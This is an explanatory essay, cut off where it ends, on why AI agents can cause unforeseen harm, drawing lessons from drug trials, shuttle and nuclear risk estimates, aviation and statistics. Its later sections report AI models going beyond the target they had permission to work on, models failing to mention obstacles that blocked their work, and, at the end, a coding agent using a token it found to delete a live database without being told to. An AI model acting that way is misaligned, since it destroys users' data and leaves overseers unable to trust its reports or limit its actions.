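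In a 2017 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. A serious safety problem emerged after approval for 71 of them, or 32%. The researchers counted three withdrawals, 61 new or stronger "boxed" warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and 59 public safety alerts. The first of these typically came about four years after a drug's approval.

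Problems were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved through its accelerated program, or just before a deadline for its decision. Haste may have contributed, as it did with the 737 MAX, although the accelerated program is for serious diseases, whose drugs may be inherently riskier. Most of the 71 drugs stayed on the market because doctors could manage the risk once they knew about it. The count is a poor guide to how many patients suffered, since a single warning might concern a handful of people or thousands.

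Regulators can also approve a drug without knowing its best dose. The FDA approved the cancer drug sotorasib at 960 milligrams a day, but Singhera and colleagues note that in a later trial, patients also responded to 240 milligrams. Companies have traditionally given cancer patients as much of a drug as they can tolerate. This made sense for older chemotherapy, but some newer drugs reach their full effect at much lower doses, so patients may suffer side effects from the higher dose without any added benefit.

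Based on these figures, of 1,000 drugs that enter Phase II, about 206 fail for safety reasons and 142 reach the market. If 32% of those 142 later have a serious safety problem, that is another 45. Trials therefore catch more than four times as many dangerous drugs as doctors and regulators discover afterward. This ratio is approximate because the figures come from different years. A problem that emerges on the market can also affect far more people than one that emerges in a trial.

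### What AI developers can learn from drug trials

A staged trial works even if nobody has predicted what will go wrong, because it limits the number of actions that can do harm before anyone can catch it. Suppose a drug badly injures one person in 20 and no model predicted this. If the company gave it to a million people at once, the drug would injure 50,000. In a trial of 50 people, it would injure two or three, and the company would stop.

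AI developers could do the same by giving a new agent to 50 customers, then to 5,000, and then to everyone, pausing at each step to look for harm. They also have an advantage over drug companies, because they can run an agent a million times in a test environment without hurting anybody. But these tests, too, can lack predictive validity. If the patient records in a simulated hospital are always complete, a million test runs won't show how a scheduling agent behaves when half of a record is missing. Tej Azad, Harlan Krumholz and Suchi Saria, whom Shaywitz quotes, sum up the remedy for medical AI as "study form = use form", meaning that developers should test a system with the same users, information and constraints that it will have in practice.

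Some harms don't show up in a trial of any realistic size because they depend on how many people use the product. A trial of an antibiotic in 3,000 patients can't show how quickly bacteria will become resistant once millions of people take it. AI agents could cause many more harms of this kind, since many of them can compete for the same appointments or send drivers to the same bridge. Most drugs affect only the person who takes them, so the record of drug trials probably makes staged testing look more effective than it would be for AI agents.

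An approved drug also stays the same molecule while it is on sale, and a company that wants to change it has to run new trials. AI suppliers replace the models behind their products every few months, often without asking customers. A hospital that tested its scheduling agent in the spring may be running it on a different model by the fall.

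## How did past calculations of accident risk compare with what happened?

A drug company can test a new drug on 50 people before selling it to a million, but nuclear engineers can't melt down reactors to measure how often meltdowns happen. They have to calculate the risk, as NASA's engineers did for the Space Shuttle. An AI agent that simulates a plan to look for side effects would rely on a similar calculation. Many of the engineers' predictions are now old enough to check against what happened.

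### How engineers calculate a risk nobody has seen

The standard method is probabilistic risk assessment, which NASA (2016) describes as a way to work out what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Engineers start with an event that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe, and draw a tree that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. They give each branch a probability, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results for the paths that end in disaster. Even if no cooling system has ever failed completely, they can estimate the chance that one will from records of how often pumps and valves fail and operators make mistakes.

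In 1966, General Electric calculated that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophic failure. Three major systems would all have to fail, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, so the company multiplied the three probabilities together. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, cites this as an early example of the method.

The multiplication is correct only if the systems fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each system's failures come from floods that disable all three at once. The chance of a catastrophe from floods alone would then be 1 in 1,000 per year, a thousand times General Electric's figure. The Fukushima nuclear complex in Japan had 13 backup generators. If each independently had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 85 billion. In March 2011,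 a tsunami disabled 12 of them together.

Engineers can add floods to the tree once they think of them, but the total leaves out any path that nobody has thought of, including failures that interact in unexpected ways.

### The Space Shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

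NASA could have based its estimate on past rocket flights. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that extra care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had no crew. Because the Shuttle did, they wrote, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". But the need to protect a crew was not evidence that the Shuttle was safer.

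Managers also treated successful flights as proof of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when engineers cut it three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

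NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68 missions. The chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' figure had been right.

NASA later used its most complete risk model and 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. collectSPACE reported the result as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the Challenger accident. A later paper gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. By these figures, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten. But at odds of 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the accident without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or hindsight may have made the recalculation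 too pessimistic.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, reports that the space shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk fell sharply only after accidents made those causes obvious. It also rose once, by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam and more debris began hitting the shuttle.

Other rockets had hidden risks too. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compared the total risk of early flights with the part that engineers knew about and understood.

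| Rocket | How it was developed | Total early risk compared with known risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | From an existing rocket, replacing unreliable parts | About the same |
| Atlas | Under fairly strong time pressure | 3 times |
| Space Shuttle, before Challenger | With new technology, under significant time pressure | 5 times |
| Molniya/Soyuz | Under extreme time pressure | 10 times |

They suggest allowing for a total risk of up to ten times the calculated risk when developers use very new technology under extreme time pressure. Many AI companies work under these conditions, although most of the evidence comes from spaceflight. Delta is the encouraging case because its engineers kept a design whose early faults had already shown up.

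### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full risk assessment of US nuclear power plants. A team of 60 people, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, worked on it for three years. The study estimated that each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. The team examined thousands of possible accidents. It admitted that it could not prove the list was complete, but thought it unlikely that it had missed anything that would significantly change the overall risk.

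Outside reviewers praised the method but criticized some of the calculations and the summary's confident tone, and the commission disowned the summary. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, notes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator errors as important causes of meltdowns, and this accident involved both. But their estimate left out the inadequate control-room instruments that helped turn the leak into a meltdown. Rasmussen's study was more useful for identifying weaknesses than for measuring risk.

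Researchers have since compared the prediction with experience. They measure experience in reactor-years, where one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year.

| Source | Core melts counted | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | About 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5: the same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | About 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
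| Raju | 8: the same five, plus three smaller meltdowns | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Lévêque | 11: also includes three accidents at early reactors | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |

These rates are 4 to 15 times Rasmussen's figure. Raju counts Fukushima as three meltdowns because all three reactors contributed to the total years of operation, which is the right way to calculate the average number of meltdowns per reactor-year. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are weaker evidence against the prediction than three unrelated accidents would be. Whether to count Chernobyl is also disputed, because Rasmussen's team studied only water-cooled US designs and Chernobyl's reactor was a very different Soviet one.

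Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the gap if Chernobyl is counted. If the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year were correct for every reactor, the chance of three or more separate accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two would be about 17%. A defender of the estimate could reasonably call that bad luck, but only by using the count most favorable to the estimate.

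Researchers also estimate risk from near misses. They estimate the chance that each one would have become a core melt, add up these chances, and divide by the number of reactor-years. Ten near misses with a 1 in 100 chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, would imply a rate of 1 in 10,000. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used this method in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018) and concluded that the risk at US reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They cite an official estimate of about 1 in 430 per year for 1969–1979, far above Rasmussen's figure, but their results support current estimates below 1 in 10,000. So Rasmussen's number was probably much too low when he published it, but may be closer to the truth now, after expensive repairs and better training.

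The near-miss method still depends partly on the risk models it is supposed to check. Wheatley and colleagues note that the US regulator's models missed 30% of significant near misses from 2000 to 2010. They also warn that their method may miss rare disasters more extreme than a plant was built to withstand.

*The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) reports that the Fukushima plant was designed for a wave of 3.1 meters, but the one that hit it was over 10 meters high. Safety assessments generally assumed that outside power would return within 24 hours, but the plant was without electricity for 11 days. A computer model had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at less than 1 in 50,000 per year. The historical record was a better guide, since historians had identified six large earthquakes on that stretch of coast since the year 869, probably all above magnitude 8,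 or roughly one every 200 years.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk also has to include the chance that the argument is flawed:

**total risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)**

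Suppose experts calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Their argument looks very solid, so you give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, you put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The second part of the formula is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

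The correction matters only for very small risks. This table uses the same two chances of 1 in 1,000 throughout.

| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |

An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers' theory was fine, but their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. An AI system could check all its arithmetic and still make this kind of mistake if its model of the world left something out.

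Ord and colleagues' main example is particle collider safety. Some people feared that RHIC, a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 1 in 500 million per year, partly because similar collisions happen naturally in space. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

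After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the physicists' reasoning. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so correcting the flaw gave no reason to think the collider was dangerous.

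The method's obvious weakness is that nobody knows the risk if an argument is flawed. If that risk were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the correction would disappear. For example, a flawed proof that dropping a pencil is safe doesn't make dropping it dangerous. Ord and colleagues answer that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Their correction is therefore most persuasive when someone can describe how the harm might happen.

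If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The added risk in the example then falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But asking the same AI model to check a plan twice does not produce two independent arguments, because the model may repeat its mistake.

Better AI could also make flawed arguments rarer, but people would have to check millions of a system's safety arguments against what happened to show that only one in a million was flawed. Until then, they should distrust an agent's estimate that the risk of disaster is one in a billion. There is less reason to distrust its estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of a scheduling mistake, because people can soon check that by counting the mistakes.

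### Why flying became so much safer

Commercial aviation is a complex technology, and harm from it has become steadily rarer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and his former student Jan Reig Torra calculated the number of passenger boardings per passenger death, according to Fortune (2025) and MIT News.

| Period | Boardings per death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
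| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk per boarding fell by a factor of 39. Passenger numbers grew only about tenfold between the early 1970s and 2019, so total deaths fell too. Rasmussen's team had predicted that nuclear power would become safer with experience, as aircraft had, but airlines gained experience much faster.

Airlines operated 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). Across that many similar flights, a fault that causes an accident once in a million flights will soon show up. IATA counted 51 accidents that year, 43 of them not fatal, so investigators could often learn what went wrong without anyone having died. The eight fatal accidents killed 394 people on board, up from 244 in 2024, but one year's change is weak evidence about the long-term trend.

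After an accident, manufacturers and airlines can fix every aircraft with the same fault, but only if investigators publish what they find. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* says IATA is worried that late investigations are holding back further improvements.

Aircraft engineers also find many faults before anyone flies. Feynman explained that they usually test an engine's materials first, then its parts, and then the whole engine. NASA designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once, which made cracks and worn bearings harder to understand and more expensive to fix. Testing still helped, as the engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the listed problems appearing in the first half and three in the second.

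### Does AI have the same advantages?

AI agents get many trials. A popular agent could complete more tasks in a week than airlines complete flights in a year, but the tasks vary far more than flights do. Suppliers also keep replacing the underlying models, so an agent's past record may be about as useful for judging its current version as one aircraft type's record is for judging another.

People can recover from most mistakes by today's agents. For example, a programmer can restore deleted code from a backup, and a clerk can correct a booking. The aviation record is a poorer guide to agents that run power grids or move money, because a plane crash doesn't bring down other planes, while one mistake by such an agent could affect millions of people before anybody responds.

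If the company kept a full log, investigators of an AI accident can often run the agent again from the same starting point, thousands of times if necessary, which crash investigators can't do. It is harder to understand why the agent acted as it did. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lists this difficulty, along with AI systems' ability to adapt to new contexts, among the main obstacles to using the engineers' method on AI. Developers train most of a model's abilities together, so they can't estimate its risk from well-understood parts, as aircraft engineers do.

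Of the four conditions, shared findings is the one AI meets least well, because most AI companies can keep their near misses private. It is also the easiest to change, because it depends on rules and habits rather than on how the technology works.

None of this will provide a record of very rare disasters. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that Challenger's engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that decision-makers must often use rough expert estimates. Ord and colleagues suggest testing such estimates by checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. If a hospital's new agent makes ten times as many minor booking errors as its developer predicted, the managers should not believe the developer's figure for serious errors.

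## Why can a system with good foresight still be surprised?

A hospital can count minor booking errors to find out whether to trust a developer's predictions, but only for the kinds of errors and patients it has already had. An agent whose predictions are usually right can still cause harm that nobody expected. Statistics, decision theory and the sociology of accidents each give reasons for this, some of which apply no matter how clever the agent is.

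### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the hospital tries its scheduling agent on 3,000 bookings and finds no dangerous mistakes. If the true rate of dangerous mistakes is *p* per booking, the chance of a clean record over *n* bookings is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If the agent made a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 bookings, it would have about a 5% chance of completing the hospital's 3,000-booking trial without one, so 1 in 1,000 is about the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well. Statisticians use a shortcut to estimate this limit, dividing three by the number of clean bookings. An agent that handles 200,000 bookings a year could pass this trial and still make about 200 dangerous mistakes in its first year. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the hospital would need three million clean bookings, which would take 15 years at that volume.

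The calculation assumes that later bookings are like those in the trial, and distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the hospital takes over a small clinic that uses different codes for urgent cases, and 2% of bookings now come from there. The trial included none of these, so it gives no upper limit on how often the agent gets them wrong. If the agent got every one wrong, it could make about 4,200 dangerous mistakes a year. A longer trial at the old hospital wouldn't have ruled this out, though nobody would expect that many. The managers would need a new trial, or a good understanding of how the agent reads the codes.

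A long calm period can help cause a failure. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a problem called bursting, which engineers encountered in the 1970s and 1980s when they introduced controllers that continually updated their own model of the machine they ran. While the machine ran steadily, the controller received too little varied data to keep its model accurate, and its estimates drifted. Eventually the controller began to swing back and forth. The swings supplied fresh data, the model recovered, and everything looked normal again. Bursting occurred only when a controller was running real equipment, so its designers could not predict it.

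Testers can also look for failures instead of waiting for them. In an experiment that Williams and Yampolskiy discuss, researchers trained an agent against an adversary that chose difficult conditions rather than random ones. This exposed failures that random testing would rarely have found. But an adversary can vary only what its designers let it vary. For example, it might scramble patients' records in many ways without ever using another clinic's codes.

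### Estimating the failures nobody has listed

People can't assign a probability to a specific kind of failure they haven't thought of, but they can still estimate how often unlisted kinds of failure will occur. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method for doing this while working as codebreakers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a company has recorded 200 incidents with its agents and sorted them into kinds, and 40 of the kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing rule is

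**chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all incidents**

which here is 40/200, or 20%. To see why, pick one of the 200 incidents at random and pretend that it hasn't happened yet. Its kind will be missing from the other 199 only if it occurred just once, and that is true of 40 incidents in 200.

If the company has 50 incidents a month, it should expect about ten of next month's to be of kinds it has never seen. It can also track whether new kinds are becoming rarer. If it reaches 1,000 incidents and only 30 kinds have occurred exactly once, the estimated share of incidents that will be of new kinds falls to 3%. This would support the foresight claim, and few arguments about unknown unknowns can be checked this directly.

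The rule's estimate depends on how the company defines a kind of failure, because finer categories produce more kinds that have occurred only once. If the company treated every incident as unique, the estimate would be 100%. The rule also can't predict how bad a new kind of failure will be, and slow harms that nobody traced to an agent won't be among the 200 incidents.

Above all, the 20% applies only while the same agents do the same work. If the company replaces the underlying model or lets the agents make payments, the old incidents are little guide to how many new kinds of failure to expect. The rule is also nearly useless with very few cases. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima each went wrong in a different way, so the rule gives a 100% chance that the next core melt will be of a new kind.

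### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The foresight claim depends on an agent comparing many plans and choosing a good one. But an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan is also more likely to pick one whose score is too high. The decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose an agent estimates how many hours of waiting each of ten new schedules would save patients per week. The schedules are equally good, and each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of a mistake) of 10 hours. The agent picks the schedule with the highest estimate, which is the one it overestimates most. On average, the highest of ten such estimates is 1.54 standard errors too high, so the schedule will save about 15 fewer hours per week than the agent predicted. With 1,000 schedules, the highest estimate is 3.24 standard errors too high, or 32 hours.

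A better model of the hospital would make smaller errors. But if the standard error were halved to 5 hours and the agent used its extra speed to compare 1,000 schedules instead of ten, the chosen schedule would be overrated by 16 hours, no less than before.

This example is the worst case because no better schedule existed. The next table also covers schedules whose true savings differ, with a standard deviation of 10 hours. It shows promised and actual savings in hours per week, compared with the average schedule.

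| | 10 schedules, error of 10 hours | 1,000 schedules, error of 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good: promised | 15 | 16 |
| Equally good: actual | 0 | 0 |
| Different: promised | 22 | 36 |
| Different: actual | 11 | 29 |

When the schedules differ, the better model and wider search save patients 29 hours instead of 11 and cut the shortfall from 11 hours to 7, so the curse is no reason to prefer an agent that considers fewer plans. But it does mean we should expect less than the agent predicts. That includes safety if the score counts harm to patients, since a plan can score highest because the agent underestimated a side effect.

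Smith and Winkler propose moving every estimate toward the average before choosing. In the lower half of the table, an agent with a 10-hour error should halve each schedule's apparent advantage. Its estimate for the schedule it chooses would then be right on average. But the agent has to know how large its errors typically are, which is hard under distribution shift.

The curse also favors unusual plans. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 schedules resemble ones the hospital has used before, while ten are so strange that the agent's estimates for them have three times the usual error. If all the schedules are equally good, the agent will choose one of the ten strange ones about 78% of the time. A powerful search can therefore lead an agent away from the cases it understands. Shrinking the strange plans' scores more than the other plans' scores would prevent this, if the agent can tell which plans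 are strange.

### Accidents that no single part causes

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He had studied Three Mile Island, where several small faults combined in a way the operators couldn't make sense of at the time. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) explains the two features that he thought made a technology dangerous.

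The parts of a complex system can affect each other in ways nobody planned. When a system is tightly coupled, trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for a sick professor. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a simple sequence. Perrow feared systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants.

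In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues thought that AI was already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products connected one model to another. Companies now run large teams of agents. The paper also gives an early example of harm from coupling. In 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The mistranslation would have been harmless if someone who read Arabic had checked the post first.

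A system can also produce a bad result when every part works roughly as intended. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical employee who has a stressful afternoon and tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software reads all this and classifies ordinary stress as a crisis. The chatbot responds with a crisis plan, and the employer receives a formal report about the employee.

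Testing each part separately would miss problems that arise only when parts are combined. A product with 20 parts needs 20 such tests, but it has 190 pairs of parts, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million possible combinations. AI could work through long lists of combinations, but different companies often own the parts, and each can usually see only its own. Agents may also choose their tools while they work, so a combination may not exist until an agent uses it.

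The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that Perrow's theory explains very few accidents and that nobody has defined complexity or coupling well enough to measure them. If investigators call a system complex only after it fails, the theory can't be proved wrong. Hopkins later argued that even Three Mile Island had ordinary causes, such as managers' failure to act on warnings. Aviation is also a problem for the theory, because flying became far safer even though Perrow considered aircraft fairly complex and tightly coupled.

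Other researchers have studied organizations that do dangerous work for years with hardly any serious accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy list features these organizations share, including backup systems, constant training (often in simulators), and staff who can make decisions on the spot. They also summarize an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two schools, which holds that a good safety record makes people complacent, so they gradually depart from written procedures. This causes little trouble until an emergency requires everyone to work closely together, which they no longer know how to do.

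Shrivastava and colleagues add that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if an accident is unlikely to happen while the system is in use. If a fatal combination of faults occurs once in 10,000 years on average, a plant that runs for 40 years has only a 0.4% chance of experiencing it. This is a good argument for one plant, but if 1,000 hospitals each used a similar system for 40 years, they should expect about four such accidents in total.

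Perrow is most useful as a guide to design. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling between a language model and a car's controls by adding a screen where the driver confirms each operation. This would stop some errors from spreading even if nobody had predicted them, though it would add some delay. Adding more parts for safety is less reliable. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which confused the operators further, and an AI monitor that gives a wrong explanation could also confuse the people relying on it.

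### Games without instructions

All of this would matter less if AI systems coped well with unfamiliar situations. Since March 2026, researchers have had a good test of this in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 simple computer games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of colored squares and has a few buttons but no instructions, and has to work out what the buttons do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

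The foundation invited ten members of the public to try each game, and kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. Scores depend on how many actions an AI system takes compared with a fairly good human player. For each level,

**score = (human's actions / AI's actions)²**

up to a small bonus for beating the human. A system that needs ten times as many actions gets 1% for that level. A low score can therefore mean that a system got through some levels clumsily, as well as that it failed to finish them.

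The best of four leading models scored 0.50% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark at its launch, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Six months later, the scores were very different, as the table shows. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and from an announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

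| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not available |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

An agent that loses track of what it has learned can be surprised by the same thing twice, in games and outside them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels in an adapted setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The low early scores were therefore partly due to forgetting.

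These results are strong evidence that novelty alone does not make AI fail. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with moving guards, including one that compared its predictions with what happened. An agent that checks its predictions this way can discover that its model of the world is wrong before acting on it again.

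A system with good foresight can still be surprised, because the model still learned the rules by trying things. A bad move in these games hurts nobody, and some of the games have an undo button. If a hospital's agent learned the meaning of another clinic's urgency codes by trial and error, its mistakes could harm patients. Learning something in half as many actions is safer, but a single action can still cause irreversible harm.

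ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called the model impressive but said nobody yet knew how robust its new ability was. He expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

Some of the rise may also come from practice. The foundation suspects that companies' models had trained on puzzles from its two earlier tests, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' color code without being told it. To make practice less useful, the foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones. It also found that preparing a model for some games may not help it with others. Researchers built custom setups for Claude Opus 4.6 around three public games, then tried them on games they hadn't seen. One setup raised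 the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another game.

Cheaper models are much further behind. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3 but 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with puzzles that don't require exploration. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and 61.3%. Differences in setup may explain part of the gap between these models and the leaders. Still, a company that chooses a cheap model because it did well on familiar problems can't assume it will do well on new ones.

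### Can a system tell when it is out of its depth?

A capable agent doesn't have to understand a new situation to avoid doing harm in it. It could notice that something is unfamiliar, then stop, ask a person, or take a small step that it can undo. People do this all the time, and it is probably the best reply to the surprise claim. But it works only if the agent recognizes that something is unusual. In Arnold and Toner's story about taxis that brake for a singer's face on a bus, the software would detect an ordinary face, so nothing would prompt it to ask for help.

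*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested one way for an agent to detect its own likely mistakes. Four models each answered 200 questions that required facts from several articles, ten times per question. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where a model's runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% where they followed four or more. Hard questions caused some of this difference, but for most of the models, disagreement between runs still predicted errors after Mehta allowed for difficulty.

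For the three models in this comparison, stated confidence hardly helped to identify wrong answers. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, its stated confidence would correctly indicate which was which 48% to 55% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Disagreement between runs would do so 65% to 74% of the time.

A cautious agent could run each question three times and answer only when the runs agree. For three of the four models, this raised accuracy from between 74% and 82% to about 88%, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions, so a hospital would need staff to handle the rest. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, the models took much the same path each time and were still marked wrong, although some of those answers were correct but worded differently from the answer key. Such consistent errors made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total but only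 25% of Llama 3.1's. Claude was the more accurate and consistent of the two, so a more reliable model's remaining mistakes may come with less warning. These models are now old, and two are too few to establish a trend.

Newer models have become more careful in some ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models given difficult or impossible tasks go beyond the target they have permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a big improvement, but a clean test record doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the test had 300 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, and that limit would apply only to tasks like those in the test.

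Mowshowitz quotes the research company SemiAnalysis, whose tests of professional work include a measure of alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on it, against 9.3% for the next best model. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz still finds it bad at working out what users want and says it often does more than they asked. An agent that doesn't realize it has misunderstood a request won't know to ask.

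An agent also needs to tell people about the surprises it notices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A hospital that builds a scheduling agent on one of the new models would have to write and test such instructions itself.

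## What have accidents with AI agents looked like so far?

Agents already work with people's real files and databases, and in 2026 several destroyed data that their users wanted to keep. Most public accounts come from the victims or from companies with a reputation to protect, but they are detailed enough to compare with the foresight claim and the surprise claim.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login or key was not the one the system expected.

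The agent found a token on the user's computer that let software send commands to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database. It used the token to delete a storage volume, though nobody had told it to delete anything. It presumably assumed that this would affect only the test system, but the volume held the live database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

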